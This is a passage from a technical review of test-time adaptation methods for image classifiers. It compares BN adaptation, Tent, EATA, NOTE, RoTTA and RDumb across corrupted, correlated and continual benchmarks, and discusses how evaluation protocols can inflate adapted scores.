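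Most of the newer results use a different measure, because researchers in test-time adaptation usually report plain accuracy or error only at severity 5, the strongest of the five levels. This choice affects the figures even for a single network. Yu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 from torchvision at severity 5, with batches of 64. Schneider and colleagues tested a torchvision ResNet-50, almost certainly with the same weights, at all five severities.

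| ResNet-50 | Fixed | BN adaptation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| mCE | 76.7 | 62.2 | 14.5 |
| Average error, all severities | 60.8% | 49.3% | 11.5 |
| Average error, severity 5 | 81.8% | 68.3% | 13.5 |

All three rows describe much the same improvement. The severity-5 error is higher because it leaves out the milder corruptions, where the network does better. The mCE includes them but divides the network's errors by AlexNet's. A severity-5 error alone can't be converted into an mCE, because the mCE also depends on the network's errors at the other four severities for each type of corruption.

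EATA, a newer adaptation method, gives this ResNet-50 an error of 51.7% at severity 5. That figure is not directly comparable with AugMix's adapted mCE of 51.0, because in both columns of the table the mCE is five or six points lower than the severity-5 error. EATA's mCE would therefore probably be well below 51.

### What gradient steps add

Yu and colleagues ran the main methods on this network under the same conditions, so their results give the cleanest measure of what gradient steps add to BN adaptation. Tent adjusts the scale and shift of each BN channel to make the network's predictions more confident. EATA does the same but skips pictures with overly uncertain predictions and keeps the parameters near their original values. SAR also filters the pictures, and looks for parameter values where small changes do little harm.

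| Method | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| BN adaptation | 31.7% |
| Tent | 43.8% |
| SAR | 45.9% |
| EATA | 48.3% |
| EATA, ten passes through the pictures | 51.0% |

BN adaptation adds 13.5 points, and EATA adds a further 16.6. The 2020 scores therefore greatly understate what this network can do with a long, uniform stream of test images. The leaderboard's mCE scores support this conclusion. With RPL, a plain ResNet-50 scores 50.5, which is nearly 12 points better than the 62.2 from BN adaptation and better than any fixed ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues tested.

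The gain shrinks in the harder, continual version of the test, in which the corruption changes and nobody resets the model. Maharana and colleagues collected published results for this version in July 2026. Error rates at severity 5 were 82.0% without adaptation, 65.2% with BN adaptation and 62.5% with Tent. The best method, RMT, which learns from a slowly changing copy of the network, reached 54.8%. Tent's advantage over BN adaptation is 2.7 points here, compared with 12.1 in Yu and colleagues' test, presumably because its mistakes on one corruption carry over to the next.

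The order of the methods changes too. CoTTA, another method that learns from a slowly changing copy, is 4.9 points worse than Tent in Yu and colleagues' test but 6.3 points better in the survey. Some of this reversal occurs because CoTTA was designed for changing conditions, and some may come from unrelated differences in set-up. BN adaptation keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so resetting the model can't affect it, but its error is still 68.3% in one source and 65.2% in the other. Differences of about three points between papers may therefore mean very little.

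### Networks without batch normalisation

Gradient methods can also adjust the scale and shift in other kinds of normalisation layer, so they can adapt networks that BN adaptation can't. Two papers from 2026 tested this with pictures arriving one at a time. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* covers the same kind of network and a vision transformer with layer normalisation, which, like group normalisation, works within a single picture.

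| Accuracy at severity 5, one picture at a time | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 24.1% | 51.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 55.3% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 60.6% |
| Best new method | 49.6% | 63.4% |

(DeYO filters the test pictures by checking how predictions respond to altered copies. In the ResNet column, the unadapted score comes from the *Multi-Hypothesis* paper and the rest from Hwang and colleagues.)

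The best methods add 19 points to the ResNet and more than 33 to the transformer, so an adapted track no longer favours BN networks. Maharana and colleagues argue that BN-centred methods, among which they include Tent, fail on transformers for structural reasons, whatever the benchmark. That is true of BN adaptation, because a transformer has no BN statistics to replace. But the claim is too strong for Tent, which adds almost 22 points to the transformer here by adjusting its layer-normalisation parameters.

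These methods process one picture at a time, but they carry their updates forward, so by the thousandth foggy picture the model has already adapted to the 999 before it. Their scores therefore belong with the adapted ones.

The current scores are also an unreliable comparison of one kind of normalisation with another. Without adaptation, the group-normalised ResNet-50 gets 30.6% and the BN version 18.2%, a much wider gap than Schneider and colleagues' results suggest. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) takes its BN network from the torchvision library and its group-normalised one from timm. If the 2026 papers did the same, the gap may be due as much to differences in training as to the normalisation layers. Schneider and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because they trained the networks without BN themselves and reported the training settings, although their BN networks were also ready-made.

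Rankings of gradient methods are also less stable when pictures arrive one at a time. The *Multi-Hypothesis* paper includes five runs of DeYO on zoom blur that differed only in random seed, and accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The final entropy was nearly the same in all five, so the bad runs could not be identified from the network's confidence. On fog, Hwang and colleagues found that recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs. A leaderboard that accepted one run per entry could easily put such methods in the wrong order. The problem is much smaller with batches of 64. Yu and colleagues, who kept the pictures in a fixed order, report a spread of 0.08 points for EATA, 0.66 for SAR and none for BN adaptation.

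## Whether real inputs arrive in uniform batches

As a control, Schneider and colleagues tested BN adaptation on a shuffled version of ImageNet-C, where one batch might mix images corrupted by fog, pixelation and noise. Adaptation lowered ResNet-50's average error by only 0.2 percentage points on the shuffled batches, from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with 11.5 points on batches sorted by corruption.

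The network and the kinds of corruption were the same in both tests, so nearly all of the gain comes from the grouping. Group normalisation (57.3%) and Fixup (56.8%) did better on the shuffled images without adaptation, so someone with a mixed stream of inputs would have gained more by changing the network than by adapting it.

Nado and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They mixed 5 and then 19 types of corruption in batches of 500, on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and report that BN adaptation still beat the fixed network, though by less than on sorted batches.

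The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Schneider and colleagues measured how often the network was right. In their main comparison, Nado and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right. An overconfident network can become better calibrated without labelling any more pictures correctly. Mixed batches could easily have this effect, because mixing squeezes the values passed to the next layer closer together, as with the pooled hazy and dark pictures earlier, and this probably makes the network less confident.

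Accuracy may rise a little too, if most corruptions shift a channel's statistics in the same direction. The average over 19 corruptions would then describe a corrupted picture slightly better than clean statistics do. This shared shift seems to add about 0.2 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, though it could add more on CIFAR-10-C. Batch size is unlikely to explain the difference, since 500 pictures already give steady averages and a bigger batch would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

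### Photographs and drawings with no added corruption

The images in ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have no added corruption, so these sets give some idea of what happens when a batch has no single condition to correct. The table shows Schneider and colleagues' error rates for ResNet-50 on two of them, with ImageNet-C for comparison.

| Error (%) | BN, fixed | BN, adapted | Group normalisation | Fixup |
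|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, sorted | 60.8 | 49.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 61.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| ObjectNet | 78.2 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |

Each picture in ObjectNet is unusual in a different way. Adaptation reduced error by only 2.2 points, while group normalisation did 7.4 points better than the fixed batch normalisation network.

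The paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R also differ from one another, but adaptation gave a larger gain on them, and the adapted network had the lowest error of the four. Seven more robustly trained networks also improved on ImageNet-R, by 1.8 to 5.3 points, with batches of 2,048. These images presumably differ from the training photographs in roughly the same way, for example by lacking fine photographic texture.

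The ordinary photographs in ImageNet-V2 have no shared shift to correct, so adaptation can only replace good statistics with noisier ones. Nado and colleagues found that adaptation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32%, and that of an ensemble of ten networks from 65.50% to 62.08%. The single network's calibration improved even though its accuracy fell, which supports the explanation above for the mixed corruptions. Schneider and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

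Adaptation hardly changes accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. In Nado and colleagues' test, it raised a DenseNet-121's accuracy from 1.80% to 1.87%.

The loss on ordinary pictures matters for a system that adapts all the time, because most lenses are clean on most days. Suppose adapting gains 11.5 points on corrupted batches and loses 3.7 on ordinary ones. It then helps on average only if at least 24% of batches are corrupted. If the loss is 0.4 points, as Wu and Johnson measured when they recomputed statistics on clean validation pictures, the threshold falls to about 3%. These figures come from different experiments, so the calculation is rough, but adapting on small batches clearly helps overall only if corruption is fairly common.

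### A batch full of cars

A batch of pictures that all have the same haze can still have an uneven mix of labels. Neighbouring video frames usually show the same objects, so their labels are correlated in time. For example, a car's camera records other cars for minutes on a motorway, then pedestrians when the car reaches town.

In an example with invented numbers, one channel in a network responds to wheels. Its average value is 3 on cars and 1 on pedestrians, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. The training data held equal numbers of cars and pedestrians. The test weather is the same as in training, so adaptation has nothing to correct.

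| Batch | Mean | Variance | Average car (3) becomes | Less typical car (2.5) becomes | Average pedestrian (1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cars, as in training | 2 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| 90% cars | 2.8 | 0.61 | 0.26 | −0.38 | −2.30 |
| All cars | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.00 | – |

During training, the next layer learned that about 0.9 means a car and about −0.9 means a pedestrian. In the batch of cars, an average car comes out at 0, halfway between the two, and a slightly unusual car comes out at −1, close to the value that meant a pedestrian. The network has subtracted the evidence that these are cars because every picture in the batch contained it. BN adaptation assumes that whatever a batch has in common is irrelevant to the label, which is true when the pictures share haze but not when they all show cars.

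Long runs of one class cause a further problem for methods that take gradient steps. Tent, for example, trains the network to make more confident predictions, and on a run of cars the network can become more confident by labelling everything a car. It will then misclassify pedestrians when they appear.

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the damage by running the same methods on the same corrupted pictures in two orders. They used a ResNet-18, batches of 64 and the highest corruption severity. In the shuffled streams, classes arrived at random. For the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, they bunched each class together by drawing uneven proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration parameter δ = 0.1 (lower values bunch the classes more tightly). For the correlated ImageNet-C stream, they sorted the pictures by class.

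| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| BN adaptation | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| NOTE (new method) | 20.1 | 21.1 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

BN adaptation halves the error on CIFAR-10-C when the stream is shuffled but raises it by 31 points when the stream is correlated. The ranking of methods also changes. CoTTA is the best of the older methods on shuffled streams but one of the worst on correlated ones. LAME, which adjusts only the network's output probabilities, does slightly worse than no adaptation on shuffled streams but is the only older method that helps on both correlated streams. On the correlated CIFAR-100-C stream, BN adaptation barely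 changes the error (65.0%, against 66.6% without adaptation), perhaps because a batch drawn from a hundred classes is more varied.

Sorting ImageNet-C completely by class is an extreme test, since few cameras record fifty images of mugs followed by fifty of buses. The CIFAR-10-C stream is less extreme but still strongly bunched by class. Gong and colleagues found that most methods recover accuracy as batches get larger or as δ rises, which makes the stream less bunched.

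### Correcting each picture and keeping a balanced memory

Their own method, also called NOTE, has two parts. The first is a normalisation layer that looks at one picture at a time. It compares the picture's channel mean with the stored mean, and changes the statistics only if the gap is too large to be chance:

$$\mu=\mu_s+\psi(\mu_{\text{pic}}-\mu_s;\,\lambda),\qquad \psi(d;\lambda)=\begin{cases}d-\lambda & d>\lambda\\ d+\lambda & d<-\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

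λ is four times the standard error expected for a mean taken over one picture. With a stored mean of 0 and λ = 0.8, the layer would normalise a picture with a channel mean of 0.5 as usual, but would use a corrected mean of 1.2 for a picture with a channel mean of 2. It treats the variance in the same way.

The second part is a memory of 64 past pictures. To keep the predicted classes balanced, the method replaces pictures from whichever class has the most. The network adapts to this memory instead of the latest batch.

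The layer produced most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C, 17.7 of the 21.2 points gained. Used alone, it cut error from 42.3% to 24.6% with the inputs in either order, and adding the memory brought error down to 21.1% on the correlated stream. Because the layer corrects each image without using any others, this result favours scoring inputs singly. But Gong and colleagues put the layer into the network during training, so NOTE, unlike BN adaptation, can't be added to a finished network. The memory also contributed much more on CIFAR-100-C, where the layer alone cut error from 66.6% to 54.5% and the two together cut it to 47.0%.

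### When the corruption changes as well

As a car drives from motorway to town, the rain may also stop. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) tested both difficulties together, using streams that ran through 15 corruptions at the highest severity, one after another. Labels were bunched as in the NOTE experiments, and the model was not reset between corruptions.

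| Average error (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| BN adaptation | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| CoTTA | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| LAME | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA (new method) | 25.2 | 35.0 |

NOTE does well on the first dataset, but on the second its error rises from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. A method that handles correlated labels under a single, unchanging corruption may still fail when the corruption changes.

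RoTTA, the new method, also keeps a balanced memory, but it gives priority to recent pictures and confident predictions. It normalises with running statistics, which move 5% of the way towards the memory's statistics at each update. It also learns from a slowly changing copy of the network. Yuan and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Replacing the running statistics with ordinary batch statistics raised error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.2% to 75.4%, the same level as plain BN adaptation.

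*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, which introduced SAR, also identifies batch normalisation as a crucial obstacle to stable adaptation when streams have mixed corruptions, small batches or uneven labels. Networks with group or layer normalisation are more stable, but the paper found that they still often fail.

Later tests support both parts of that conclusion. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* includes an ImageNet-C test at the highest severity, with class proportions that change over time.

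| Accuracy (%), changing class proportions | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 21.2 | 53.1 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 56.0 |
| DeYO | 41.7 | 62.4 |

The transformer gains 23 to 32 points, so uneven labels don't rule out adaptation in general. The ResNet's averages hide some collapses. DeYO raised the ResNet's overall accuracy by 11 points but got only 1.0% of foggy pictures right, compared with 33.6% for the fixed network. Fog is an ordinary condition for an outdoor camera. On streams that mix several corruptions, the paper reports that adapting several copies of the network in different directions and averaging their predictions improves on earlier methods by 3–4%.

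### Following one object through a video

Bunched labels only partly imitate video, where consecutive frames show, for example, the same car from nearly the same angle against the same road. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *ADVMEM* from tracks, which are sequences of crops that follow one object through a real video. The benchmark has over 220,000 crops of about 23,000 objects in 21 classes, or just under ten crops per object. They added ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions and kept each corruption the same throughout a track.

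A ResNet-18 had an error rate of 9.4% on clean crops and 62.4% on corrupted ones. The methods below then adapted the model to three kinds of stream, in batches of 64. SHOT-IM rewards confident predictions that are spread evenly over the classes.

| Error (%) | One crop per object, shuffled | Whole tracks, random order | Whole tracks, similar objects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
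| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |

Tent and SHOT-IM give large gains with one crop per object, but with whole tracks they are about as accurate as random guessing among 21 classes. The corruption is the same, but a batch of 64 crops from whole tracks covers only about seven objects. SHOT-IM pushes predictions toward an even spread of classes, which helps on shuffled crops but doesn't match the classes in these batches.

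RoTTA handles whole tracks in random order but not tracks of similar objects grouped together. Alhuwaider and colleagues attribute this to its memory, which starts empty and may have no examples of a class until late in the stream. They tried filling the memory beforehand with synthetic images, made by altering random noise until the network assigned it a chosen label. Giving SHOT-IM a memory filled this way cut its error to 48.9% in the random order. In the grouped order, the lowest error was RoTTA's 75.5%. The fixed network's error on the shuffled crops was only 62.4%, so the safest choice in the most realistic of these streams was probably not to adapt.

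A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that near-duplicate frames cause additional harm. On CIFAR-10-C with bunched labels, RoTTA's error was 27.6%. It rose to 66.8% when Alhuwaider and colleagues repeated pictures within each batch to imitate a video clip, compared with 44.1% for the fixed network. RoTTA balances its memory by class, but this is evidently not enough when the pictures in it are copies of each other.

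### How long a condition has to last

Schneider and colleagues found that 32 to 64 shuffled pictures are enough for most of the gain from adapting, and Nado and colleagues put the figure at about 100. Many real conditions last long enough to supply that many pictures. But these counts are for unrelated pictures, and a system would need about 300 crops from the track benchmark to get 32 different objects.

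The methods designed for correlated labels also take longer to adapt, because they change their statistics slowly. The old values in RoTTA's running statistics lose half their influence after about 14 updates, or roughly 900 pictures at one update per batch of 64. NOTE moves its statistics by 1% at a time with its usual settings, so the same change takes about 4,400 pictures, although its single-picture correction works from the start. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR streams, each corruption lasted for 10,000 pictures.

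Recorded data can show whether real conditions last long enough. Gong and colleagues tested three such streams in their natural order. KITTI is driving footage, with rain added by software. HARTH comes from people who wore motion sensors during everyday life, and ExtraSensory comes from people's own phones over seven days. In HARTH and ExtraSensory, the shift is a person whom the network didn't see in training.

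| Error (%) | KITTI with rain | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 |
| BN adaptation | 35.4 | 68.6 | 56.0 |
| Tent | 39.6 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| LAME | 11.3 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| NOTE | 10.9 | 51.0 | 45.4 |

The shared condition lasted in all three streams. Each new person supplied on average about 5,600 samples in HARTH and 700 in ExtraSensory, far more than 100. BN adaptation still made performance worse on every stream. People sleep for hours and then walk for minutes, so a batch from one person tends to contain one activity, and Gong and colleagues attribute the harm to this. Adaptation therefore needs labels that vary within the batch, as well as the lasting condition that the original argument for adapted scores relied on.

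KITTI is weaker evidence than the other two streams because the fixed network's error rate was only 12.3%, which left little for adaptation to improve. Driving datasets in general provide limited evidence about how long conditions persist. SHIFT, a large driving dataset with gradual changes of weather and time of day, is a simulation, so its designers chose how long each condition lasts. ACDC has about a thousand real photographs each of fog, night, rain and snow, but they are sorted by condition, so they don't show whether a car would meet a thousand foggy scenes in one stretch. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures 18,000 frames in ten minutes of rain, which is plenty even for NOTE, but only 600 in a 20-second tunnel, nearly all of them showing the same walls and the same few vehicles.

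The WILDS collection covers three more settings:

| Setting | What stays the same | Inputs in that time | Order of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera | The camera and its position | About 600 photographs per camera | Bursts of one animal, many empty frames |
| Tissue slide from a new hospital | The stain and the scanner | About 8,500 patches per slide | Neighbouring patches look alike |
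| Cell-imaging experiment | One laboratory run | About 2,500 images | Close to even, by design |

A wildlife camera may stay on the same tree for months, but its pictures change from colour to infrared every evening, and if an animal lingers, every picture in a batch can show that one animal. Its batches are more like those from the motion sensors than those from ImageNet-C.

The hospital and the laboratory come much closer to a uniform batch. Both usually have all the images before anyone needs the answers, so they can shuffle them first. A car can't do this because it hasn't filmed the later frames yet. Shuffling doesn't help if a slide contains no tumour, so a hospital would be wise to pool slides from several patients. The cell-imaging experiments avoid this problem because the biologists put almost every treatment into every run. Their batches have one shared condition, thousands of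 images and an even mix of labels, much like those of ImageNet-C under full adaptation.

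## Which protocol choices inflate adapted scores

An experimenter can raise an adapted score by giving the method something that no deployed system would have, such as the correct labels for the test pictures. That score is inflated because nobody who uses the method will be able to reproduce it. Other choices give the method something that only some systems have. For example, a hospital knows when it switches to a new scanner, but a car gets no warning before mud hits its camera. An improvement that depends on such a warning is a conditional gain, because only systems that get the warning can reproduce it.

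### Choosing settings with the test labels

Methods that take gradient steps need a learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Many have further settings, such as how uncertain a prediction must be before EATA skips the picture. An experimenter who tries several values on the test pictures and reports the most accurate run has used the labels, even though the method does not use them. This also favours methods with many settings, because there are more combinations to try.

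Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much this matters. They ran a ResNet-50 through the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 in batches of 10, with 8 combinations of settings for most methods and 8 more for EATA and SAR. Then they picked one run per method by several different rules:

- the highest accuracy on all the test labels
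- the highest accuracy on 100 randomly chosen test pictures with labels
- the highest accuracy on labelled clean pictures after adaptation
- the settings that worked best on another dataset, CIFAR-100-C
- the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions

| Accuracy (%) | All test labels | 100 test labels | Clean pictures | Other dataset | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 36.0 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
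| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Tent | 31.4 | 30.3 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 31.3 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 8.4 |
| MEMO | 25.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.6 |

(AdaContrast trains the whole network to treat altered copies of a picture alike.)

EATA leads when the experimenter chooses settings using every label, but falls 4.4 points behind AdaContrast when the choice is based on clean images. With settings taken from the other dataset, EATA does worse than the unadapted network, which scored 18.0%. Choosing settings by entropy fails badly for Tent because Tent already works by lowering entropy, so the rule picks the run that has gone furthest towards confident but wrong predictions. The choice of rule makes little difference to MEMO, which resets the model for each image, so the effects of a bad setting don't accumulate.

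Tuning on all the test labels plainly inflates scores, because anyone who had those labels would not need the classifier. A factory could label 100 pictures, and tuning on that many came within a point of the best run in most of Cygert and colleagues' experiments. But their 100 pictures came from the whole test set, and a factory can only label pictures its camera has already taken. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) makes the related objection that tuning separately for each kind of stream requires knowing in advance which kind will arrive.

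The usual remedy is to tune on ImageNet-C's four hold-out corruptions, as Schneider and colleagues did with N. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends tuning all settings this way and then testing on other datasets. It also reports that well-tuned simple methods can match elaborate ones. Yu and colleagues instead tuned each method on Gaussian noise and kept those settings for the other 14 corruptions, so their averages include one condition whose labels they had used. BN adaptation with large batches has nothing to tune, so this problem doesn't affect the gains three teams found in 2020.

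Generous tuning also makes a failure more convincing. Alhuwaider and colleagues searched extensively for each method's best settings, and Tent still did no better than guessing on whole video tracks.

Cygert and colleagues point out that AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO adapt using altered copies of the test images, and that some of the alterations are also used to build ImageNet-C. RMT's copies include Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions that models are not allowed to train on, so its lead in published continual results may come partly from adapting with noise that is also in the test. Rerunning RMT without the overlapping alterations could check this.

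### Resetting the model when the corruption changes

Most ImageNet-C tests reset the model to its trained state before each new corruption, so any errors it learned while adapting to one corruption can't carry over to the next. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) ran the same methods with and without these resets. They averaged the scores without resets over 11 orders of the corruptions.

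| Error (%) at severity 5 | Reset at each corruption | Never reset |
|---|---|---|
| EATA | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 84.6 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 88.4 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 65.3 |

(SHOT, like SHOT-IM, rewards confident predictions spread evenly over the classes.)

Without resets, Tent and SHOT have a higher error on average than the fixed network, whose error is 82.0%. Tent's result also depends heavily on the order, with a standard deviation of 16 points. EATA and SAR lose only about four points, probably because they skip pictures with unreliable predictions and so train on fewer mistakes.

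Whether users would see the 27 points that Tent gains from resets depends on whether something tells the system when its inputs change. A hospital can reset its model when it installs a scanner, and NIST told speaker recognition systems whenever the target changed. The left-hand column, with resets, is a fair forecast for those users, but it is inflated for a car in changing weather, where the driver would get something closer to the right-hand column, without them. Experimenters can report both with one more run.

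The continual tests in Maharana and colleagues' survey neither reset the model nor give it boundary information. The model usually gets one gradient update per batch and can't go back to earlier data. Maharana and colleagues identify two dangers in this setting. Errors can accumulate as the model learns from its own wrong guesses, and the model can forget what it knew before deployment. The researchers stress that it forgets the general ability that was checked before deployment.

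A stream of only corrupted pictures measures that forgetting indirectly. In one experiment, Alfarra and colleagues tested it more directly by adding the clean validation pictures at the end of the stream. They found that methods that don't skip unreliable pictures could lose a lot of accuracy on the clean ones.

Maharana and colleagues also limit their survey to covariate shift, so the results it collects can't show how well methods work when the right answer changes, as in their example of a road surface that is safe when dry but unsafe when wet. The survey doesn't cover changes within a class either, such as a "car" class that contained mostly saloons in training but contains trucks in use. A good score in the standard continual test is therefore evidence only about changes in appearance.

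### Showing the same photographs again

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) points out that ImageNet-C consists of 75 copies of one validation set. The repetition can't help a model that resets between conditions, but if it keeps its updates through 15 corruptions, it sees every photograph 15 times while adapting. It might label a mug correctly in the brightness condition and take a gradient step that makes it more confident. When the same photograph returns under impulse noise, some of the model's success could come from having learned that photograph. A model inspecting new parts in a factory all day would get no such help.

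None of these experiments isolates the memory effect, so its size remains unclear. Yu and colleagues provide indirect evidence by letting several methods go through each corruption's images ten times before scoring them. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for Tent, 2.7 for EATA, 4.1 for SAR and 7.7 for CoTTA. Those gains combine the effects of repeated exposure to the same images and more gradient steps, so they don't give the size of the memory effect either.

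Making ten passes over the test inputs brings a separate gain, available only when the inputs can be stored and the answers can wait. A hospital that has stored a week of slides and needs the answers on Monday can go through them ten times, but a phone app can't.

An experimenter could remove the repetition from a continual test by dividing the 50,000 photographs into 15 groups of about 3,300, giving each corruption a different group, and rotating the groups over several runs. Comparing the resulting score with the ordinary one would show how much the repetition raises the score.

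### Stopping before the method collapses

A method that slowly damages the model can still have good average accuracy if the test ends early enough. Press and colleagues call a model "collapsed" once its accuracy falls below that of the same network without adaptation, and they built a much longer test to find out which methods cause collapse.

The usual long test joins the 15 severity-5 sets of ImageNet-C into one stream of 750,000 pictures. Difficulty jumps around in such a stream, since fog and impulse noise are not equally hard, so a falling curve might only mean that a harder corruption has begun. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), keeps difficulty steady:

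1. It applies two corruptions to each picture, with severities in steps of 0.25.
2. It gradually turns one corruption down and the other up, then moves to the next pair.
3. It chooses each step so that a fixed ResNet-50 stays near a target accuracy of 34%, 17% or 2%. To find the right steps, Press and colleagues scored more than 463 million corrupted pictures.
4. Each run has 7.5 million pictures, and there are 27 runs with different difficulties, speeds and orders.

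The medium level is about as hard as the 750,000-picture stream, so the streams in the two columns below differ mainly in length and in how smoothly the corruption changes.

| Accuracy (%), ResNet-50 | 750,000 pictures | 7.5 million pictures, medium level |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| BN adaptation | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
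| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps parameters near their original values. It looks better than EATA on the shorter stream but is almost useless on the longer one. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights at every step to protect against collapse, but it collapses too. BN adaptation avoids collapse because it carries nothing from one batch to the next.

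Many published results on continual adaptation come from streams of 75,000 pictures. Maharana and colleagues list an error of 62.5% for Tent, well below the 84.4% in Press and colleagues' 750,000-picture test. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 75,000 pictures in 42 minutes, 750,000 in seven hours and 7.5 million in just under three days, so a system that runs for five days without stopping would process more pictures than any of these three test lengths.

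CCC also repeats photographs, although with random crops and flips. It draws on the same 50,000 validation images, so each appears about 150 times per run. If repetition helps adaptive methods at all, it didn't help enough to prevent most of them from failing.

Press and colleagues propose RDumb, the last row of the table, as a baseline remedy. It runs ETA's objective and returns the model to its trained state every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures, regardless of the corruption. They chose the interval using the hold-out corruptions. Since RDumb is essentially ETA with regular resets, the resets account for most of the difference between 1.1% and 38.9%. They don't rely on information about when conditions change, so they don't inflate the score as resets at known boundaries can. On a vision transformer, EATA also fell below the fixed network (38.5% against 42.0%), while RDumb reached 50.2%.

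*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds the same long-run decline on natural shifts such as ImageNet-R. It also criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after every reset and the reset interval is one more setting to choose. The second criticism matters more for a benchmark, because an experimenter could tune the interval on the test labels. The drop is limited for BN networks, since just after a reset the model is doing ordinary BN adaptation, which on the medium level still beats the fixed network by more than 10 points. Even so, a driver would prefer a method that didn't discard all its adaptation at fixed intervals.

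A short test stream can also hide the harm done by a learning rate that is too high. On the normal CIFAR-100-C stream, Tent's settings, which were borrowed from another dataset, came within a point of the best accuracy. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test data ten times, those settings gave 28.7% accuracy, against 60.4% for the best settings.

A short-stream score is fair for a user who processes 50,000 pictures and then starts again, but inflated for a system that runs indefinitely. For such a system, the experimenter should report accuracy over time and include a periodic-reset baseline. The user may also need an alarm, because a collapsed model keeps producing labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates a lower limit on the adapted model's error from the model's uncertainty, and raises an alarm when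 that limit exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The monitor needs labelled clean pictures but no labels from the stream, and its guarantee against false alarms assumes that uncertainty still roughly separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Letting the pictures wait

In an ordinary test, the next batch arrives only when the method has finished adapting to the last one, so a method can take a minute per batch without losing any accuracy. A production line keeps moving, and a slow method will miss parts that pass while it is adapting.

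Alfarra and colleagues proposed a test in which batches arrive at a constant rate, set to the speed of the network without adaptation. If the fixed network needs time λ for a batch and the adaptive method needs δ, the method can adapt to only one batch in every

$$C=\left\lceil \frac{\delta}{\lambda}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A second copy of the network, with the latest adapted parameters, labels the batches in between. The table gives results on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with resets at each corruption and batches of 64 (MEMO takes single pictures).

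| Method | C, on average | Error (%), stream waits | Error (%), constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
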